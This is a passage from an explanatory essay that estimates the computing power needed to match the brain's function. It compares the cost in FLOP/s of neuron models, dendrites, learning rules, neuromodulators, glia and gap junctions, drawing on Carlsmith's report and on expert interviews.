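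The animal would then have to do well on many tasks, including some learned after it lost the tissue. A MIMO model with fixed coefficients would probably do poorly on this test, because it only reproduces a relationship between spikes that held during recording. The researchers should also test the animal as soon as they switch on the device and again some weeks later. Good performance at the start would suggest that the device produces a signal the brain can already use, while slow improvement would suggest that the brain is compensating for the device's errors.

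Researchers would also need to try simpler programs. If two stored patterns work as well as the full model, the task is too easy to provide evidence about the computing power needed. If performance falls steadily as they remove parts of the model, the smallest version that still performs normally gives a useful estimate of how many FLOP/s are enough. Even then, the estimate would apply to only one region, and the problem of scaling it up would remain.

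Computing power is unlikely to prevent such an experiment. Based on the first row of the MIMO table, modelling all 420,000 principal neurons in a rat's CA1 would take about 6e10 FLOP/s. Even with 10,000 inputs per neuron, it would take about 4e13 FLOP/s, which is less than a single V100 chip can perform. It would be harder to record from and stimulate hundreds of thousands of neurons individually.

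## How much detail a model neuron needs

The mechanistic method requires an estimate of the computing power needed for firing decisions as well as for synaptic events. Firing decisions can matter even though the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. Carlsmith counts arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, while many simulations update every neuron at least 1,000 times a second. These frequent updates roughly make up for the smaller number of neurons. The total then depends on how much arithmetic each update takes, which ranges from one FLOP to ten million or more.

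### Neuron models from simple to detailed

The simplest model neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a threshold. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) connects the units in today's deep networks to the perceptron, an influential neuron model from the 1950s. A common modern version, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The output represents a firing rate rather than individual spikes, and the unit keeps no record of its past activity.

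An integrate-and-fire neuron does produce spikes. Its voltage rises with each input and, in the "leaky" version, drains away in between. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets it. This takes as little as 5 FLOP per millisecond. But when Izhikevich compared neuron models in 2004, he pointed out that the basic version can't reproduce some things real neurons do, such as firing more slowly as a constant input continues. His own model adds a second variable:

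dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, sets v to c, and adds d to u. With different values of a, b, c and d, the two equations can produce regular firing, bursts, or firing that slows down. Simulating one millisecond of the neuron's activity takes 13 FLOP.

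Izhikevich's model has no ion channels. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which dates from 1952, calculates the voltage from the currents that flow through them:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. Each g is the largest conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels have opened, and each has its own equation. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOP to simulate each 0.1 millisecond. In the single-compartment version, the whole cell has one voltage, as if it had no dendrites.

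Detailed compartmental models include the dendrites that simpler models omit, dividing the dendritic tree into many segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Hay and colleagues built one in 2011 for a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained a deep network to imitate that simulated cell.

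Carlsmith scaled these models up to 1e11 neurons:

| Model | Cost of one neuron | What it reproduces | What it omits | FLOP/s for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold unit (ReLU) | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | A firing rate that grows with the input | Single spikes, recent history, dendrites | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOP per ms | Spikes, bursts, firing that slows down | Ion channels, dendrites | 1e15 |
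| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | The currents that produce a spike | Dendrites | 1e17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 1e7 FLOP per ms | Spikes and voltage of a simulated cell with dendrites | The mechanisms inside the cell, learning | 1e21 |
| Detailed model of Hay and colleagues | perhaps 1e10 FLOP per ms | Voltage throughout the dendritic tree | Most of the cell's chemistry | perhaps 1e24 |

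The last row is a very rough guess. An early version of the deep-network study reported that the network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model, and Carlsmith multiplied the computation the network needs by about 1,000.

The rows are not quite comparable. Carlsmith counts synaptic transmission separately, so the first three rows leave out the computation needed to add up the inputs. The deep network's row includes that computation, because the network receives 1,278 synaptic inputs directly, and more than half of its arithmetic is in the layer that processes them.

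The time step can matter as much as the choice of model. One study of integrate-and-fire networks found that standard numerical methods needed steps of about 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce the neurons' synchrony accurately. Simulating each neuron would then take a thousand times as much computation as with 1-millisecond steps. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond steps in his simulated networks, which recognise digits and continue sequences of them.

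Christiano suggested saving arithmetic by collecting a neuron's inputs over several steps and then computing all the spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar appears to go further and budget 1,200 FLOP for a firing decision only when the neuron spikes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, this would reduce the Hodgkin-Huxley total from 1e17 to between 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s.

### Why the cell's inner chemistry might not matter

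In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that tracking the states of all the brain's protein complexes would take about 1e27 FLOP/s. Amodei suggested that this much detail may be unnecessary, because a process inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. So a model that sends the right signals in response to its inputs is detailed enough, however much chemistry it leaves out. Carlsmith based his mechanistic method on this argument.

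The argument allows a modeller to replace the chemistry with a summary, but it doesn't show that the summary takes little computation. Several experts thought it probably does, because a neuron receives and sends only a limited amount of information. Carlsmith was unsure how to make this step rigorous, since even a short input can require a lot of computation. For example, finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took about 900 years of processor-core time. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second. Neurons don't seem to be factoring numbers, but a count of bits alone can't rule out a calculation that takes a lot of computation.

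The summary also has to change over time, because learning alters how a neuron responds to its inputs.

### What Dong Song thinks is enough

Song's opinion is especially relevant because he helped build the hippocampal prosthesis. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Dong Song, September 19, 2019* (2019) summarises what he told Carlsmith. Song rejected the view that human-level intelligence requires simulating quantum phenomena or single ion channels. He didn't think it requires Hodgkin-Huxley dynamics either. He thought a spiking neuron model is enough if it has "a rich array of input-output behavior".

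Song's reasoning is close to Amodei's. Neurons are the brain's basic computational units, and they communicate by spikes. Variables inside a neuron affect the neurons it connects to only by helping determine when it spikes. A model that reproduces the relationship between each neuron's incoming and outgoing spikes, and connects the neurons correctly, should therefore reproduce the brain's function. Song also thought the Hodgkin-Huxley equations contain a lot of redundancy. Many combinations of ion channels produce the same behaviour in single neurons and in small circuits, so fewer equations should be enough.

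He set two conditions that limit how far this supports models that need little computing power. The model needs a detailed plan of the brain's connections, both local and long-range. Some simplified spiking models are also probably not sufficient, including linear integrate-and-fire neurons, the Izhikevich model, and the models in his own MIMO system.

One of the prosthesis's builders doubts that its neuron model would be good enough for human-level intelligence. This is a strong reason not to assume that 1.4e16 FLOP/s, the estimate from scaling up a 16-input MIMO model, is enough for a brain.

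The notes of the conversation give no figure in FLOP/s for Song's answer. It may not lie between the Izhikevich model's 1e15 FLOP/s and the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 1e17, because the Hodgkin-Huxley model in that comparison has no dendrites. A spiking model that responds in rich ways to inputs all over a dendritic tree could need more than 1e17 FLOP/s, even without simulating ion channels.

Song strongly believed that a spiking model can recover the large majority of brain function, though he said this would be hard for him to prove. He believed that many neuroscientists implicitly agree. He thought most would hesitate to say whether reproducing spikes is enough to reproduce brain function. But if they had to vote on the level of detail most relevant to the majority of brain function, he guessed that most would choose spiking neurons. He accepted that spikes can't explain everything. For instance,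 neurons create electric fields, and he could not rule out that these matter. He also considered detailed biophysical models valuable for other purposes, such as curing neurological diseases.

Other experts who favour spiking models differ on how much detail is enough. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, are adequate. Izhikevich has claimed that his two equations differ from a class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. If that is right, his model seems to lack nothing as a description of how one compartment produces spikes. Song's objection would then have to concern something else, such as how the neuron combines its inputs.

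### Experts who expect more detail to matter

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019) records a more cautious view. De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, said that many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation and are closer to "the way we do things". He would rather study the brain's mechanisms first, which may eventually show what a model can leave out.

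He also argued that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying. Two other experts drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the first neurons probably did something very simple and that evolution is more likely to recombine simple parts than to fill each cell with complicated computation. Human neurons also don't look very different from those of much simpler animals. Carlsmith did not look into this further, and neither argument yields a numerical estimate.

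Stephen Larson's work on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, made him doubt that very simplified neurons will be adequate. He recommended planning for the worst case while the question is open. He also warned about selection bias. If simple models have succeeded only on the easy circuits, their success is little evidence that they would work on the rest. OpenWorm had not captured even half of the worm's behaviour, but computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, so this is weak evidence that each neuron needs a lot of arithmetic.

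A well-studied circuit in the stomach of crabs and related animals shows how hard it is to interpret a successful simple model. Its roughly 30 neurons produce rhythms that control the stomach's muscles, and single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar output, which suggests that a modeller doesn't need to copy each cell precisely. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that its biophysics also lets it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do.

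A single neuron helps the locust jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the electrical activity in the neuron's dendrites and cell body carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do these operations directly with very little computation. So complicated biology can sometimes implement a very simple function.

The consensus in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation was that the necessary level of detail lay between a spiking network, which would take 1e18 FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's metabolism, which would take 1e25. The attendees were not a random sample, and emulating a brain may be more demanding than matching its performance. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019) reports that Cao, a philosopher, does not believe the brain's computation has a privileged description, or a single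 correct level of detail.

Most neuroscientists work with fairly simple neuron models, but this doesn't show that simple models are enough. Simple models are easier to run, fit to data and understand, so a researcher may choose one and still believe that a working brain model would need more detail.

### What it means to predict a neuron's spikes

Simple models can look very accurate. A 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner reported that they predict 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells and 60 to 100% of those of fast-spiking inhibitory neurons. Romain Brette and Gerstner matched 96% of spikes to within 2 milliseconds with an integrate-and-fire model, but those spikes came from a more detailed model rather than a living cell.

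"Predictable", like "explainable variance" in the studies of vision, excludes variation that no model could match. Researchers often divide a model's score by how closely the neuron's own responses agree across repeats of the same input. Naud and colleagues (2014), for example, matched 50% of the spikes of layer 5 pyramidal cells, or 72% after this correction, so the cells' own responses must have agreed only about 70% of the time.

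This correction is fair if the variation is noise. In a living brain, some of it may come from inputs the experimenter didn't control, such as signals about what the animal is doing or paying attention to. The correction would then overstate how much of the neuron's function the model captures.

Many of the best scores come from slices of brain tissue, which have almost none of the usual background synaptic activity. Experimenters typically inject a fluctuating current into the cell body, which bypasses most of the dendritic tree. De Schutter noted that integrate-and-fire models fit this kind of experiment very well. A good fit shows that the model can turn current in the cell body into spikes, but not how thousands of synaptic inputs produce that current.

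A more informative experiment would require recording every synaptic input to a neuron in a living animal, or delivering any chosen pattern of inputs, and current tools can do neither. The pattern matters because some dendritic effects are stronger when several inputs arrive close together in both time and place. A model without dendrites could therefore pass every test that lacks such clusters.

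A simulated cell avoids the measurement problem because all its inputs are known, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces a real neuron. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, did not think it obvious that even detailed compartmental models capture what a neuron does.

Researchers also usually don't know what task the neuron helps to perform. Stephen Baccus, who models the retina, gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The error might barely affect the model's average score, but it would matter a great deal to an animal that needed to see the tiger. Carlsmith compares spike prediction to predicting a conversation from statistics about common sounds, volume and turn-taking. Such a model could get many details right without ever producing a meaningful sentence, while a model that predicted "good day" instead of "hello"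 would score badly even though the two mean the same thing.

The disagreement about accuracy is partly about whether the brain uses the timing of each spike or only the firing rate, which is the number of spikes over some period. Modeling precise timing takes more computing power, because it requires much shorter time steps than the 10 milliseconds that a model of rates can use.

Much of neuroscience uses firing rates, and so do some implants that read movement signals. In other cases, spike timing matters. Barn owls, for instance, work out the direction of a sound from timing differences of a millisecond or less between spikes.

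The main argument for rates is that the timing of spikes varies from one trial to the next, which would make it an unreliable code. Brette replies that this variation needn't be random, because the neuron's state may differ between trials. A simulation by Izhikevich and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman also supports rates. They changed one spike among millions, and the whole network's firing reorganised within half a second. Noise in a real brain shifts spikes all the time without ruining its performance, so the brain probably doesn't depend on the exact time of each one. Carlsmith guesses that rates are sufficient in many contexts but not all, and an estimate of the computing power needed for every task the brain can do has to include the exceptions.

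### How much arithmetic dendrites could add

In the simplest models, dendrites only carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites also change how inputs combine, so two inputs together can have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Dendrites can also produce spikes themselves. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendrites in living animals and found that they spiked five times as often as the cell bodies during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. The researchers suggested that dendritic spikes could account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. If so, the spikes probably do something useful, since the brain has little energy to spare.

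Amodei argued that modelling what dendrites do need not take much computing power. Many kinds of dendritic computation amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum. Because dendrites form a branching tree, there can't be more of these nonlinear steps than inputs.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition costs 1 FLOP and a nonlinear step costs 10. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP per update. Now divide the inputs among 10 dendritic subunits:

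10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The first term is the computation in the subunits, and the last two are the sum and the nonlinear step at the cell body. The model can do more, but needs only 11% more computation. Even with a separate subunit for every input, it would need only about 12,000 FLOP, or twelve times the original.

This conclusion depends on how one counts the synapses' operations. The calculation includes arithmetic for every input at every update. If a program instead does arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives, 1,000 inputs at one spike per second require 1 FLOP per millisecond. A hundred subunits that each apply a 10-FLOP function every millisecond would then require 1,000 times as much computation as the synapses. For 1e11 neurons, that comes to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same as the Hodgkin-Huxley estimate.

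Experts gave several reasons to expect fewer subunits than this. Baccus recalled estimates by Bartlett Mel, who studies dendrites, that about five would be enough. Others have argued that some active processes in dendrites mainly stop distant inputs from fading on the way to the cell body, which would make the neuron behave more like a simple sum. Druckmann, however, was not persuaded that modelling dendrites must take little computing power.

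In 2015, Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated a much higher figure of about 1e21 FLOP/s for the brain by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. Kurzweil put the upper bound for simulating a personality at 1e19 calculations per second, allowing 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover interactions in dendrites. Both figures depend on an assumption about how much dendritic activity a program has to calculate explicitly.

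### The seven-layer network

Dettmers's total is about the same as the one Carlsmith got by scaling up the network of Beniaguev and colleagues. That network at least comes from an experiment, though on a simulated cell. Beniaguev and colleagues fed random patterns of synaptic input to the detailed layer 5 model and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

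The network's first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for each of its 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 3.4 million. That makes roughly 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, or 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron. The total for the brain is 2e21 FLOP/s, or 1e21 if each multiplication and its addition count as a single operation.

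Nearly all of the difficulty came from the cell's NMDA receptors. These respond to a neurotransmitter, but the current they pass also depends on the voltage of the surrounding dendrite. One input can therefore change the effect of its neighbours, and the current lasts a relatively long time. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) report in an early version of the study that, without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough to replicate the cell. A single unit was enough for an integrate-and-fire neuron. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the full cell needed five to eight layers.

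Idan Segev told Medical Xpress (2021) that network depth could be used to compare neurons, such as those of a mouse and a human. If one type needed seven layers and another nine, researchers could say how much more processing power the second had. The team also proposed teaching a real pyramidal neuron to do a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are powerful, but Christiano was very sceptical that the experiment would work. Carlsmith points out that even if predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can.

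The more direct problem for the 1e21 estimate is that a fitted network may be much larger than the function requires. The retina networks have the same problem. Beniaguev and colleagues noted this possibility and released their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

### A much smaller model of the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. They suspected that the earlier network was so large because its design suited the problem badly. It has to work out the neuron's state from a long window of past inputs, whereas a neuron carries its state forward. Their ELM neuron does the same, using a set of memory units that each fade at their own rate. At each millisecond:

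1. Each arriving spike leaves a trace at its synapse that fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the current memory values and proposes a change, Δm, to each memory unit.
3. Each memory unit keeps part of its old value and takes in part of the change: m(t) = κm(t − 1) + λ(1 − κ)Δm(t).
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the voltage and the probability of a spike.

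In the third step, κ = exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time step and τ is how long that unit takes to fade. The constant λ controls how quickly new information enters. A version called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses into 45 branches, so the small network receives 45 sums instead of 1,278 inputs.

Spieler and colleagues compared models by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen moment with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They adopted the earlier team's threshold of 0.991 for a sufficiently good fit.

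The last column below is an illustration, not a published estimate. It assumes two operations per parameter every millisecond and 1e11 neurons. For the seven-layer network, this gives the same 2e21 as before.

| Model | Parameters | Reaches 0.991? | FLOP/s for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | No (0.912) | 2.6e17 |
| Branch-ELM, smaller version | 5,329 | Yes | 1.1e18 |
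| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | Yes | 1.6e18 |
| ELM | about 53,000 | Yes | 1.1e19 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | about 266,000 | Yes | 5e19 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | Yes | 2e21 |

So a better design cut the computation needed for the same function about a thousandfold. This removes most of the support that the seven-layer network gave to estimates near 1e21. It also undermines depth as a measure of a neuron's power, since the ELM has only one hidden layer. Comparing a mouse neuron with a human one by depth would make sense only if both were modeled with the same family of networks.

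The smaller total is still about ten times Carlsmith's high-end estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions. Part of the gap comes from counting synaptic weights that a program could skip when no spike arrives. These make up about 4,500 of the Branch-ELM's 8,104 parameters, and skipping them would reduce the total to about 7e17 FLOP/s. Layer 5 pyramidal cells are also unusually large. If only the 20% of neurons outside the cerebellum needed a model this size, the total would fall further, to about 1.4e17 FLOP/s, which is close to Carlsmith's high-end estimate.

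Other considerations could bring the compute estimate back up. The simulated cell had only 1,278 input channels, while a real neuron can have 10,000 synapses. The model also has to learn its weights in advance, by a method that Spieler and colleagues don't consider biologically plausible, so the estimate for running it leaves out the compute needed for learning.

The ELM needed between 10 and 20 memory units for an accurate fit, many more than the one or two variables in integrate-and-fire and Izhikevich neurons. Performance fell significantly without the hidden layer, so the inputs combine nonlinearly. These results fit Song's view that those two models are too simple but that a richer spiking model would be enough. The success of the branch version also supports Amodei's tree argument, because simple addition within each branch was good enough, although only when the model grouped synapses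 that are neighbours on the real tree.

None of this shows that a brain needs neurons that pass the 0.991 test. The integrate-and-fire model scored 0.912, and nobody knows whether a brain-sized network of such neurons would perform worse, or whether learning and extra neurons would make up for the missing detail. Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that no neuron has to imitate another, and that the size of the model depends on how close a fit is required.

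Larger ELM neurons can do more than imitate cells. One with about 100,000 parameters reached 77% accuracy on Pathfinder-X, a test of whether a program that reads an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels can tell if a path joins two dots. Guessing would score 50%, and a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, failed to learn the task. But this ELM had more than ten times as many parameters as the Branch-ELM that matched the simulated cell, so the result doesn't show that a real neuron could do the same.

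*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) studies such neurons in networks where researchers can change the number of memory units in each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, or the reverse. Each neuron has a fixed number of synapses, and the main experiments change only how its sensory connections are spread across the input. As the title states, the value of aligning these connections with the structure of the input depends on how much each neuron can compute. The detail a model neuron needs may therefore depend on how many neurons the network has and how they are connected.

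## Brain functions that are hard to model

The neuron models compared so far mostly have fixed settings, while a living neuron changes with experience and responds to chemicals around it. Neuroscientists call many such processes hard to model, which can mean either that nobody knows the rule or that the rule takes a lot of computation to run. Someone who has never read the rules of chess might have to watch many games to work out how a knight moves, although a program can check a knight's move almost instantly. Weather is hard to model in the second sense, because meteorologists know the equations for moving air but need a supercomputer to make forecasts with them.

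Only a rule that takes a lot of computation directly raises an estimate of the FLOP/s a brain needs, and an unknown rule might take little. But a modeller who doesn't know which details matter may decide to copy all of them, which can raise the estimate indirectly.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain rise with the level of detail, from 1e15 FLOP/s to 1e43 FLOP/s for a copy that tracks single molecules. Even the three levels their workshop favoured span a factor of ten million, from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s, with the middle one at 1e22, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

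These figures are for emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. An emulation produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Carlsmith requires only that the outputs match, which may take less computation.

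### Learning rules and what they cost

A full estimate has to cover several kinds of change involved in learning. Short-term synaptic plasticity lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds and reflects quick shifts in calcium or neurotransmitter at a synapse. Long-term plasticity can require the cell to build new receptors. Intrinsic plasticity changes the neuron's own electrical properties, such as its firing threshold. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones.

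Spikes on either side of a synapse influence these changes, and so do nearby chemicals, neighbouring non-neuronal cells and the activity of the neuron's genes. Neuroscientists have no consensus model of how it all adds up to learning, so the rule is unknown. To get an idea of whether it is also expensive, Carlsmith asked experts about candidate rules from neuroscience and machine learning:

| Learning rule | What it does | Estimated cost |
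| --- | --- | --- |
| Hebbian | Strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the spikes on its two sides, sometimes with a reward signal | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
| Benna-Fusi | Gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a model with one number per synapse |
| First-order gradient descent | Moves each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error | About 2 times a network with fixed weights |
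| Second-order gradient descent | Also takes into account how that direction changes as the weights move | Far more, and it grows steeply with the size of the network |
| Node perturbation | Makes random changes and keeps those that bring a reward | Less than 2 times a network with fixed weights |

Hebbian rules are the classic proposal. Zador expected their general outline to be right, and Eliasmith uses a version in his simulated brains. Simpler synapses either change so easily that new experience soon overwrites old memories or change too little to learn. Benna and Fusi's model gives each synapse variables that change at different speeds, which lets it both learn and retain memories to some extent. The range of 2 to 30 in the table is very uncertain. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 variables to each synapse in a learning program, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long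 to run.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train deep networks. It takes about twice as much computation as running the network, because the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which produces the output. Three of the experts, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured estimates of this size, although researchers disagree about whether the brain could carry out such a procedure.

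Second-order methods are the only candidate learning method that would need a very large amount of computation, and they have little support. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them, and Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could. Node perturbation needs little computation at each step, but Richards thought that people learn from less data than it would need.

If the brain uses something like one of the other rules, learning probably multiplies the computing power needed by at most 30, which is small compared with the disagreement over neuron models. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same as for transmitting the signal, which keeps the total between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar budgets at least 10 FLOP per synaptic event for learning.

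The estimate for learning depends less on the multiplier than on the baseline it is applied to. With a Hebbian rule that runs only when a spike arrives, learning would take between 3e13 and 5e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If the same rule had to run at every synapse every millisecond, it would take between 3e17 and 5e18 FLOP/s. Kording suggested using ion channels as another baseline, since the brain may adjust them as well as its synapses, and it has considerably more ion channels than synapses.

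### Whether slow or frugal processes can be expensive

Many of the changes involved in learning are slow, which Carlsmith sees as a reason to expect that modeling them would take little computing power. Adult humans appear to grow hundreds of new neurons a day at most. Zuo and colleagues (2005) studied dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses form, and found that adult mice lost and gained only 3 to 5% of them in two weeks.

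If a human brain has roughly 1e15 synapses and 5% of them change every two weeks, about 4e7 change each second. A program that used a million FLOP for each change would need only about 4e13 FLOP/s.

Chemical changes inside the cell are slow too. Some neuromodulators set off signalling that takes seconds or longer because molecules have to diffuse, and biologists call a gene's activation rapid if it happens within minutes.

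But even if a synapse rarely changes strength, it might constantly track several chemical quantities to determine when to change, and a model might have to track them too. Also, not all plasticity is slow. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change in a synapse depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. De Schutter also noted that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes.

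Lennie (2003) estimates that more than half of the energy used by the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes to ordinary signalling. Neurons use 28% of the total to maintain their resting voltage, 13% for spikes and 13% to restore the charged atoms that moved during them. The remainder covers learning and everything else the tissue does. If computation is roughly proportional to energy use, then including learning less than doubles the computing power needed for signalling alone.

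The amount of arithmetic needed to model a process probably doesn't track its energy use in this way. A swinging pendulum uses almost no energy, but tracking each of its atoms would take an enormous amount of computation. The argument works only if a model can summarise the chemistry of learning, and someone who expects a high figure would deny that it can.

Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method. He replies to the sceptics that we know too little about learning to rule out a large compute requirement, but that this doesn't make a large requirement the best guess.

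### Neuromodulators

Most of the proposed brain signals that bypass ordinary chemical synapses clearly exist, and several clearly matter. Carlsmith asks only whether they would add much to an estimate of computing power that already covers synaptic events, firing decisions and learning. He compares them by speed, precision, frequency and the strength of the evidence that they affect what an animal can do.

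Neuromodulators are chemicals that regulate the activity of whole groups of cells. There is strong evidence that they affect behaviour, since they can alter how a neuron responds to its inputs and change the output of an entire circuit. Many are neuropeptides, which are larger than ordinary neurotransmitters and which neurons release much less often. Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimate that a neuron must fire several hundred spikes to release one packet of peptide. They describe peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. A program could therefore calculate one value and apply it to many cells, which is partly why Zador expected global signals to add little computation.

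Newer work on the roundworm *C. elegans* complicates this picture. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has over 300 neuropeptides and that researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. Many fast connections depended on the packets that carry peptides, so peptide signalling may not always be slow. However, the worm relies unusually heavily on these signals and may be a poor guide to mammals.

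These findings mainly concern what the rule is, but they might also affect how much computation it needs. If each of the brain's 1e11 neurons responded to 100 different chemicals, and a program used 10 FLOP to update each response once a second, the total would be 1e14 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. It would reach 1e17 FLOP/s only if the program had to update every response each millisecond.

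### Glia

There is now fairly strong evidence that some glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, process information, although biologists long thought that glia mostly supported neurons. The evidence is strongest for astrocytes, star-shaped cells with thin arms that wrap around synapses and blood vessels. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are failing, and then cause its behaviour to change. This is more persuasive than most findings about glia because it identifies both a computation and its effect on behaviour.

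The computation itself looks cheap. Keeping a running total of failures takes about one addition per failure.

Astrocytes can also detect activity at a single synapse. Some of their responses begin about 120 milliseconds after the neurons fire, while others take seconds. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, though textbooks used to say it had ten times as many, and astrocytes make up perhaps 20 to 40% of glia. Carlsmith reasons that if modeling a glial cell took as much computing power as modeling a neuron, including glia would probably less than double the total. One study estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which also suggests that neurons do most of the brain's computation.

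However, counting cells could be misleading. Oberheim and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human astrocyte supports and influences about two million synapses. If an astrocyte sends a different signal to each, the computing power needed would depend on the number of synapses, as it does for learning.

### Gap junctions and electric fields

A gap junction is a channel that lets charged atoms pass directly from one cell to the next. It is faster than a chemical synapse and can work in both directions. In the mouse retina, a group of neurons connected by gap junctions registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place regardless of the object's speed.

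Pearlmutter expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they are roughly linear and have no delay, though Larson thought they could produce complicated dynamics in a network. They could still require a lot of computation because current can flow at any time, so a program may have to update them at every step. At 1-millisecond steps, a gap junction needs 1,000 updates a second, while a chemical synapse that receives one spike a second needs one. At those rates, gap junctions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than synapses for their updates not to outnumber those of synapses. Carlsmith has no count that shows whether they are that rare. He guesses that they add little computation, mainly because he has the impression that experts treat their role as minor.

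Active neurons also create electric fields that can affect neighbouring neurons without any connection between them. Chiang and colleagues (2019) separated two pieces of hippocampal tissue and showed that a wave of activity could still cross from one to the other. The wave stopped when they cancelled the electric field.

It is unclear whether this matters in a living brain. The fields typically shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts below its threshold, and normal background activity may drown out such a small effect. Zador thought it very unlikely that the fields matter to the brain's information processing. If he is wrong, modeling them could take a lot of computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that an emulation might have to divide the space around the cells into small elements and calculate the field in each. But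 the fields come from many cells and act on many cells, so a much coarser calculation might be enough.

### A test on a microprocessor

Someone who understood every signal in a circuit might still not know what the circuit is for, which would make it hard to replace with something simpler. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502 to see whether they could reveal a circuit's purpose. They chose this early microprocessor, which Carlsmith also uses as an example, because engineers already know how it works.

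The chip has 3,510 transistors. Another team had photographed it under a microscope, recovered the complete wiring and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

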